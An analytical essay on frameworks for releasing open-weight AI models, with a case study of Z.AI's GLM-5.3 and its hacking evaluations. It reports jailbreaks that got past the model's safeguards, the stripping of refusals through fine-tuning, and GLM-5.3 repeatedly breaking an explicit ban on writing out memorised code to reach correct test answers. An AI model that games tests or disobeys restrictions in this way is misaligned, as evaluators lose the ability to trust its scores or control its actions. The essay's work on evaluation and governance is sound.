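Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 100 people try to use a model in an attack, and the developer will accept no more than one expected success. On a hosted service, the safeguards stop 90 of them. The other 10 can each have up to a 10% chance of success:

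10 people × 0.10 = 1 expected success

If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 can get the model's full help, so the limit is ten times lower:

100 people × 0.01 = 1 expected success

If publication also doubles the number of people who try, the acceptable chance falls to 0.5%. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the hosted safeguards work. If they stopped only half of the 100 attackers, the hosted limit would be 2%, only twice the 1% limit for open release. A developer with poor hosted controls therefore has less reason to treat the two forms of release differently, but only because its hosted service is more dangerous than it should be.

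The calculation assumes that all 100 people can run the model or use a copy that someone else has modified. Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers may be able to raise the threshold over time if the open-source community gets better at identifying threats.

The framework puts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The residual risk is broadly acceptable, including from modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
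| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example by offering hosted use while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

Open weights change the yellow zone most. Under the general framework, a developer can manage a yellow-zone model by checking users' identities, filtering requests and supervising deployment. None of this is possible after publication, so the developer has to restrict access beforehand. Monitoring the model after publication is a poor substitute. Tse and colleagues call the methods for doing so underdeveloped, and cite Meta's current framework, version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as evidence that developers acknowledge this.

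A model's risk can be rated higher or lower under DeepSeek's levels than under the zones. If every model were harmless, the best would still be L3, even though it belonged in the green zone. If the strongest open-weight model were already past a red line, a slightly weaker one would be L1, even though it belonged in the red zone. DeepSeek's comparison is easier for an outsider to check, because anyone with access to the models can repeat the tests. The zones are closer to what a safety level should measure, but two careful people could put the same model in different zones.

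Resilience is probably the hardest factor to judge. Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But people almost anywhere can download the weights, so a developer cannot rely on the defences of the best-prepared country.

The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek includes it, which seems the safer choice while there is so little evidence, since nobody could switch off every copy of a published model that behaved dangerously.

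### What openness is good for

Tse and colleagues group the benefits of publishing a model's weights under transparency, research, innovation and the spread of power, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. It helps to ask which of them require publication and which a developer could provide through narrower access.

| Benefit | What people can do with the weights | Could narrower access provide it? |
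|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Check the developer's claims and attack the model with the tools that criminals would use | Partly, but the developer would choose the auditors |
| Research | Study the model's internal workings and repeat experiments | Largely, for the researchers it accepts |
| Defence | Adapt the model and run it on private systems, without sending sensitive data elsewhere | Partly, through hosted access and hosted fine-tuning |
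| Spread of power | Build on the model and keep using it whatever the developer decides | No |

Open weights have contributed a good deal to safety research. Thinking Machines argues that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study published weights. These researchers found that a single internal signal controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, and that safety training affects mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Developers of hosted models can use these findings too.

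Defenders also benefit from being able to adapt a model and run it on their own computers. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A hospital or power company investigating an attack may be unable to send its logs to an outside company, but it can run a downloaded model on an isolated network.

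Spreading power is the one benefit that only publishing the weights can fully provide. With hosted access, the developer still decides who may use the model, at what price and for what purpose. Published weights let people adapt a model to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and they reduce the control that a few companies and countries have over the technology. This is a strong reason to publish models whose risks are acceptable, but the same loss of control is the main danger of publishing a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

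Publishing the weights does not guarantee any of these benefits. Outsiders need time, skill and equipment to inspect a large model, and someone has to act on what they find. A developer that cites outside scrutiny as a reason for publishing should also release enough documentation and test data to make that scrutiny possible.

### Giving access in stages

Some proposals grade access to a model as well as the model itself. In 2023, Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model divides access into tiers. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should often ask which channel to use rather than whether to release a model at all. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before publishing the weights.

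Thinking Machines wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, then use what they learn to decide on the next. It suggests several kinds of access before publication:

- defenders use the hosted model early, so that they can find and repair weaknesses;
- vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build protective tools;
- vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings;
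- the public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect.

Hosted fine-tuning is a useful middle step. Customers can train the model on their own data, while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can end access. Thinking Machines recommends this approach, but has a commercial interest in it because it sells such a service, called Tinker. The company accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, but considers it less risky than publishing the weights.

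A period of monitored access with little observed misuse is only limited evidence that publishing the weights would be safe. It shows what people attempt when they know the developer can see what they do and close their accounts, and some of the most dangerous users may wait for the weights.

Letting approved people download the weights carries a different risk, because one leak can make the model public. If 50 organisations hold copies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 organisations, it is about 87%. Restricted downloads can work for a small group with good security, but as the group grows, the developer should plan as if it were publishing the model.

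Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, or what would make it stop. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until a developer writes down such conditions, staged release can easily become a timetable for publishing every model.

### Inkling and the argument from marginal risk

Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk when it published Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models in the world, so the company asked whether releasing their weights would add materially to the risk that existing open-weight models already posed.

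The company ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful content. The harmful-content tests covered 17 languages and used text, images and audio. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research covered loss of control, Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered the treatment of vulnerable users. None found that Inkling was meaningfully more dangerous than existing open-weight models or, where they tested safeguards, that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker.

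Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to other open-weight models. This is much better evidence than a test of the released versions. But Thinking Machines trained the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking, so the results are weaker evidence of what a skilled group could do with the models.

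The argument for using marginal risk is that an attacker who can already download a more capable model gains little from a weaker one. Withholding the weaker model would deprive researchers and businesses of it without making anyone much safer. Developers who ignored marginal risk might spend months restricting a model that attackers had no reason to choose.

The argument holds only if the new model adds nothing that matters to an attacker. A model with the same test scores could still be easier to use, run on cheaper hardware, understand images or be easier to fine-tune. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. A claim of low marginal risk needs that comparison,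 including the cost of running each model.

### A reference that keeps rising

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also miss how small increases add up. Suppose a model scores 100 on a made-up, uncapped measure of capability in a dangerous field, and ten developers then each publish a model that scores 5% higher than the one before. The last model would score about 163, though each comparison would show only a 5% increase.

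| Release | Score | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 6 | 134 | 5% | 34% |
| 9 | 155 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

The gains multiply, so the final score is 100 × 1.05^10 ≈ 163. Every developer can act in good faith and truthfully say that its model added only 5%, yet together they have raised the ability available to everyone by 63%.

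A fixed red line limits the drift because it does not move with each release. If the line is at 150, the ninth release crosses it, even if it adds little to the eighth. If developers also keep a margin of 15 points and stop at 135, the sixth release is the last they can publish.

DeepSeek's policy only partly solves the problem. It requires a red-line analysis for any model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, so DeepSeek checks its own releases that would raise the reference. But other developers may not follow the same rule. If one of them published a model that scored 155, DeepSeek could rate its own model with a score of 152 as L1, which does not require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish the model under its general rule against unacceptable residual risk, and it might notice the risk from its record of cumulative contributions.

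A change in the reference can therefore lower a model's level even if the model stays the same. DeepSeek's hypothetical model from earlier scored 88 in cyber, against 85 for the leading closed model, and was L3. If a closed developer released a model that scored 92, DeepSeek's model would become L2. If another company released an open-weight model that scored 90, it would become L1. DeepSeek's model would be as dangerous as before, but DeepSeek would no longer need the committee's approval to publish it.

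The reference has already risen in this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model in hacking tests by the British and American government AI institutes. Under DeepSeek's rule, a model with abilities between the two would have been rated L2 before Kimi K3's release and L1 afterwards. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without refusing, so one developer's weak safeguards can loosen the conditions for another developer.

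Security requirements can also loosen as open-weight models improve. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for developers, drops its requirement to protect unreleased weights if a model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This is reasonable with respect to theft, because a thief could download the better model for free. But the comparison should be made separately for each dangerous area, since a model that is weaker overall may still be the best at one dangerous task.

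Developers should keep a model's safety level separate from the decision to publish it. The level should describe the model's own danger, measured against fixed lines, even when competitors have already crossed them. The developer can then argue that publication would add little risk. If it uses that argument to publish a model past a red line, the decision needs extra scrutiny. Anthropic's policy provides some of this scrutiny by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk. For DeepSeek, the simplest improvement would be to require a red-line analysis at L1 whenever the strongest open-weight model is near or past a red line.

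### How to measure the margin

Fixed red lines help only if a developer can tell how far a model is from them. DeepSeek requires a sufficient margin for L3 models, but ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. 程 also lists measuring this margin among the policy's unresolved difficulties.

The first difficulty is that a red line describes an outcome, such as an attack that causes unacceptable harm, so someone has to decide what test score would make that outcome plausible. If experts put that score between 90 and 110, a model that scores 88 has a margin of 2 to 22 points, and whether DeepSeek can publish the weights depends on the figure chosen.

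The margin also depends on safeguards whose strength is uncertain. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because they depend on how well safety training survives fine-tuning. A developer should therefore measure the margin from the fine-tuned model's score, with an allowance for later improvements.

A validator should ask DeepSeek for the score it associates with each red line, the highest score its evaluators could get after tampering, and the allowance it made for later improvements. It should also ask who chose those figures and whether they did so before seeing the results. If DeepSeek can say only that a margin exists, the validator cannot check it. 刘 raises a related concern that a company may not enforce its own rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

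### How long holding back helps

Withholding a model's weights does not stop other developers from reaching the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models lag leading closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. It based this on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data and gives a gap of four to eight months across all fields.

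The value of withholding a model's weights depends on how far ahead its developer is. If DeepSeek had a model as capable as the best closed ones, and other open-weight developers were four to seven months behind, withholding the weights could delay public access to that capability by about that long. If a competitor were one month from publishing an equally capable model, the delay would be about a month. If a better model were already available for download, there would be almost no delay. DeepSeek is therefore right to apply its strictest conditions at L3, where one company's restraint can achieve the most.

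AISI's estimate of the lag is not a reliable forecast of when open-weight models will catch up, because it compares release dates, and closed developers may finish their models well before they release them. The lag also depends on which abilities evaluators test. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in its evaluation, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting a flaw.

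Whether a few months matter depends on what defenders do with them. In cybersecurity, they can find flaws with the hosted model and distribute fixes before attackers have the weights. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a warning from AISI that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. It also reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run. Organisations that are slow to install updates may still be exposed when the weights appear.

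In biology, a delay of the same length would probably achieve less. New vaccines, better screening of DNA orders and larger stocks of protective equipment can take years to put in place. Withholding a model would still shorten the time people have to misuse it, but defenders could not expect to finish preparing before another developer published something similar. A model close to a biological red line therefore needs a larger margin or a longer delay, and a longer delay requires several developers to withhold their models.

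A developer that withholds weights should name the defences it is waiting for and set a date to review the decision. Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. A developer that waits only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model lets the least cautious company set the timing.

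## A release worked through: GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from Z.AI. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In August 2026, Z.AI delayed publishing the model's weights because it was so good at hacking. Several outside organisations tested the model in the two months after the release. The case therefore includes most steps of a validation, but many of them came too late to inform the decision to release the weights, as they should have.

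### From announcement to weights in two weeks

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and it set up a tiered access programme for selected security partners. Customers could also use the model through Z.AI's API and coding subscription before the weights came out, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. These accounts do not establish how long the partners had the model before ordinary customers did, but it may have been only a few days, since an outside benchmarking company had published a score for GLM-5.3 by 18 August.

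| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected defenders |
| June | Z.AI releases GLM-5.2, the previous model |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and delays the weights |
| About 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own |
| 6 October | Nathan Lambert argues that the predicted harm has not appeared |
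| Late October | The security company Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute publish their results |

Z.AI had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Only the training is in the weights that people download. Z.AI argued that open-source developers and small security teams, not just the customers of a few closed companies, should have advanced defensive tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best hacking models.

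A researcher at Concordia AI called Z.AI's delay a first for a Chinese lab, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But defenders got most of their head start from Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into complete attacks. About 20 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Z.AI's delay accounted for two of them. During those 20 weeks, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

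### Writing attacks on browser software

Four organisations have published broadly consistent figures on how well GLM-5.3 writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine on which OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. A grading tool runs each exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. The institute normally gave a model one attempt at each flaw, with up to 300 exchanges between the model and the test system.

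日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points on the first run, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The evaluators found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing to the grading tool for 32 of the 41 flaws. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then ran both GLM models again.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top stage | Flaws on which it reached at least the middle stage |
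|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The corrected score was almost 14 times the original, with the same weights. A validator who accepted the first result would have rated GLM-5.3 far below its true level. The institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so GLM-5.3's lead over that model is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2.

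Z.AI's own figure was about 8.70. CAISI measured about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, which tends to raise the average.

The attacks were also cheap. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws would cost $679 in service fees. The model achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them, meaning it could make the target run any program it chose. That is about $97 for each of the seven.

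In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that Anthropic counted 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the difference would be from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's favour, so the result doesn't show that either model is better at this task. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not fully independent, so the true range is wider.

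A 12.2% success rate per attempt is still dangerous, because someone who makes three independent attempts has about a 32% chance of getting at least one working exploit.

These figures do not show that GLM-5.3 can break into arbitrary computers. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions, fixes or even exploits. Z.AI also published a score on another benchmark, CyberGym, but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this benchmark does not measure the ability to find new flaws. In the study that introduced CyberGym, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

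Epoch AI's researchers went further and used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base model, so the difference between them came from later training. GLM-5.3 reached the top stage on eight of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another group with Z.AI's skills and resources could in principle have trained them further and produced something similar. An evaluator who tested only the released GLM-5.2 would have missed that potential.

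### The safeguards and Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.AI had significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

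Anthropic competes with Z.AI. It had also kept Mythos Preview from the public, so it had a reason to show that publishing a similar model was dangerous. The finding about safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks and its own models were the ones that did well. A validator should ask someone who sells neither model to run the same tests.

The finding about capability has much better support. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, and the Japanese institute's results are consistent with that. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and Irregular also tests models for OpenAI, so neither is entirely independent. But Z.AI's own score on ExploitBench was slightly higher than the Japanese institute's, and Z.AI gave the model's hacking ability as the reason for the delay.

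CAISI and Anthropic differ in what they emphasize about safeguards, at least for the previous model. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI is part of, added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks. The range of 64% to 100% therefore matters most for Z.AI's hosted service and for people who use the model without modifying it.

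### Irregular's simulated attacks, and answers from memory

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. Irregular's benchmark, CyScenarioBench, has 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model must choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. Irregular used the weights as Z.AI released them.

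*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had first seen this pattern of results in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

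"At least once" doesn't tell a validator how many attempts the model made. A model that succeeds once in two attempts is far more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in 50, especially on a live network where each failure may set off an alarm. The number of attempts also determines how much the ten failures prove.

The cheating occurred in other tests. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed a set of successful runs and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of them. In some runs, the code gave an early clue, and in others it supported an answer the model had already reached. This broke no rule, but Irregular also ran tests in which it explicitly banned the model from writing out memorised code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers.

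Memorised code can make a score hard to interpret. Suppose a model finds the planted flaw in 50 of 100 runs, and memorised code contributes to 40 of those successes. On unfamiliar code, the model would still score 50% if memorisation only confirmed what it had already worked out, but 10% if it needed the memorised code in all 40 runs. The original score is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to read the logs or repeat the test on code the model has never seen.

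Planted flaws make the problem worse, because a model that remembers the original code can look for what the evaluators changed. This would not reveal a real undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version contains it too. A high score on planted flaws may therefore overstate a model's ability to find new ones. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so evaluators need to allow for it in any comparison.

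The three completed scenarios still stand because they came from a different test. The model's instruction violations are also a finding. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports them alongside the attack results, and Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. A developer that tracks loss of control should count this behaviour under that risk, even if it lowers confidence in the hacking score.

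### What a quiet month can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to the warnings on 6 October. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the capability of Mythos Preview, but the weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, he argued, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". People who expected open-weight models to cripple computer networks had made a testable prediction, and it seemed likely to be wrong.

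A wave of serious security disclosures, including flaws in GitLab, followed later that month, and people began to call it "Black October". Incident responders were overstretched, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in a real attack.

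No serious attack appears to have been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early December. The October disclosures do not show that such an attack occurred, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and somebody is often already fixing a flaw when it is disclosed.

The lack of attributed attacks is good evidence against the most extreme predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals shut down power grids or banks within weeks, people would have noticed the attacks even if they couldn't tell which model was used.

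It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in crime. For the public to learn that an attacker used GLM-5.3, the attacker has to finish, someone has to discover the attack, investigators have to identify the model, and somebody has to publish the finding. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these within six weeks are 50%, 50%, 10% and 50%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0125

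Each attack would then have a 1.25% chance of becoming a public case. If there had been 20 serious attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9875^20, or about 78%. There would have to be about 240 before that chance fell to 5%, low enough for hearing about none to be surprising.

Identifying the model is probably the hardest of these steps. When criminals use a hosted model, its developer can search its records and publish what it finds, as Anthropic has done. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such records with Z.AI. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such private use could help criminals with many parts of their work. Most of that help would show up as more or faster crime, with nothing to identify the model used. Investigators do sometimes get direct evidence. The Japanese institute cites reports of attackers installing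 open-weight models on cloud computers they had taken over.

A year would be a fairer test than six weeks, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims may take months to discover a theft. Researchers should also look beyond attributed cases. They could compare the number of successful break-ins, the losses, and the time between a fix's release and the first exploitation of the flaw with the trends before August. But closed models and other open-weight models would have contributed to any change, so the comparison would reflect AI-assisted hacking in general more than the effect of GLM-5.3.

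### Which steps of a validation took place

Z.AI clearly did some of the validation work before it published the weights. Outsiders did other parts later, and public documents do not confirm whether the rest was done.

| Step | What the public evidence shows | Status before release |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold in advance | Zhipu AI had no published framework at the end of 2025, and helped Concordia AI write one only in November 2026 | Not confirmed |
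| Measure hacking ability | Z.AI published benchmark scores, and outside institutes tested the model later | Done by Z.AI |
| Test other dangerous abilities | Z.AI's stated reason for the delay was hacking | Not confirmed |
| Test the safeguards | Z.AI strengthened them during the delay, and Anthropic later got past them | Partly confirmed, without results |
| Test with refusals removed | Irregular's version refused nothing in 13 attack scenarios | Not confirmed |
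| Train the model further for hacking | No published result | Not confirmed |
| Release in stages | Security partners and customers had access before the weights came out | Done |
| Set conditions for the next stage | Z.AI announced a date for the weights at the outset | Not confirmed |
| Get an outside opinion on the decision | Security partners tested the model | Not confirmed |

Z.AI may have run tests that it never published, so "not confirmed" does not mean that it skipped the step. But a validator can give credit only for evidence, and should ask Z.AI for the missing results.

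The announced date is the most worrying item. Before its partners had finished testing, Z.AI told the public to expect the weights in two weeks. It could still have postponed the release, but it would have had to disappoint customers and explain the delay. A better announcement would have left the date open and named the results Z.AI needed before publishing.

Two weeks was also too short for much of the work. OpenAI delayed larger training runs by more than two weeks because of a single accident during a test. Outside evaluation can also easily fall behind releases. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open-weight models was limited, but GLM-5.3 had already been available for download for a month.

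### Which level GLM-5.3 might have received

The ratings here apply the published definitions to the evidence above. They are not findings by Z.AI, CAISI or any of the other evaluators.

Under OpenAI's capability thresholds, GLM-5.3 would probably be High in cybersecurity. It wrote working exploits cheaply and completed some multi-stage attacks without refusing. Critical looks unlikely for the released model, because that level requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. GLM-5.3 scored 52% on ExploitBench in the Japanese tests, against Astra's 100%, and it failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios. The tests do not properly rule out Critical for a modified model, though. Nobody has published a test of a version of GLM-5.3 that a skilled team trained further for hacking, and further training had already produced a large improvement over GLM-5.2.

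GLM-5.3 would get no level for hacking under Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview and criticised the release of GLM-5.3 over the risk of cyberattacks.

Under a comparative scheme such as DeepSeek's, GLM-5.3 would be L2. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, but scored only as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the comparison covered only browser exploits and used Mythos Preview as the leading closed model, the result would be close to L3. Either way, Z.AI would have needed a red-line analysis before publishing, and no such analysis is public.

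Judging by the capability rating, the two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Lambert's "acceleration" and Anthropic's conclusion that criminals now have significantly more ability both fit OpenAI's High level, which means a significant increase in an existing danger. Their dispute is over whether a developer should publish a model at that level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before outside customers get access to a High model. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, its safeguards would have to keep working on other people's computers. Z.AI has published no evidence that they do, so under that rule it should have kept the model on its own servers.

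## Enforcing a level after the weights have spread

Suppose a developer publishes a model it considers safe, and six months later a university team shows that a fine-tuned copy can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The model now belongs at a higher safety level, but the safeguards for that level are designed for a developer who still controls the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that once a published model has entered the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem of sites that host the model, companies that run it, people who modify it and those who defend against misuse.

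The right response depends partly on why the rating changed. If someone built a better tool for using the model, other models of similar ability may need new ratings too. If the original evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the developer should recheck everything else those evaluators cleared. In both cases, modified copies probably have the same dangerous ability as the original, so they should get the same level until tests show otherwise.

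### What each party can still do

The developer can warn the public, take down its own download page, stop issuing updates and publish a safer successor. A warning helps businesses that use the model, but attackers can also learn from it which model to download. The developer can reduce this problem by telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, as software security researchers usually do.

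Withholding updates puts some pressure on businesses that want support and bug fixes, but little on attackers, because the weights they already have keep working. Releasing a successor without the dangerous ability has a similar weakness, because people don't have to adopt it, and those who want that ability have a reason to keep the old model.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can remove the model. That makes it harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't affect copies on private computers or on sites that refuse to cooperate. The site also has to find the derivative models. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards stripped out appeared after its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

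In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, as Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Trust the Label*. Developers had already trained models on it, and the withdrawal did not change those models.

Sites can also check who downloads a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of Swiss open models, describes a gated download that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. This is a light check, since people can agree to the policy without intending to follow it. But if a site also keeps contact details, it can warn those who downloaded a model when its rating changes. Strict identity checks would deter more people, but only from new downloads, and only if every major site used them.

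Cloud providers matter because many users rent the expensive chips that the largest models need. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of controls at the point where a model runs, finds that safeguards in the surrounding software, such as sandboxes and limits on which tools the model can use, still work after fine-tuning unless the person doing it also controls that software. It concludes that monitoring and filtering each fail alone against such a person, while checking which model is actually running can succeed. These conclusions come from reasoning about each control, not from experiments.

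A cloud provider could therefore refuse to run a model on a shared list of dangerous ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes capping the computing power available to customers who have not proved what they are running. Both measures miss attackers who own their hardware, use a small model or break into someone else's cloud account. A provider that rents out bare machines usually can't see what its customers run, and many customers pay for that privacy.

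Businesses that modify or deploy the model are the most likely to cooperate. They can switch to another model, add filters or cut off the model's access to sensitive tools. But they have to know that their product contains the reclassified model, and records are often too poor for them to find out.

Defenders are the only group whose work doesn't depend on finding copies of the weights. A repaired software flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses, and a company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one without knowing how the customer designed it.

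### Licences disappear as people modify models

A developer can forbid certain uses in a model's licence and require people to pass the restrictions on. Google's terms for its Gemma models, for example, require anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences often change as people modify models, and that some models with non-commercial licences have derivatives under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

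Many developers choose licences that cannot carry such restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the popular Apache 2.0 licence grants rights so broad that it leaves no legal room for limits on use. In that study's sample, 17.8% of models had custom licences with use restrictions, and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate use policy. The Apertus models combine an Apache 2.0 licence with an acceptable-use policy at the download gate, so someone who gets a copy from a friend may never see the policy.

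The largest study of what happens to these restrictions is *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026). They collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware, through up to ten steps of modification.

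The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If it starts at 100%, the share left after *h* steps is:

0.5^(h / 1.31)

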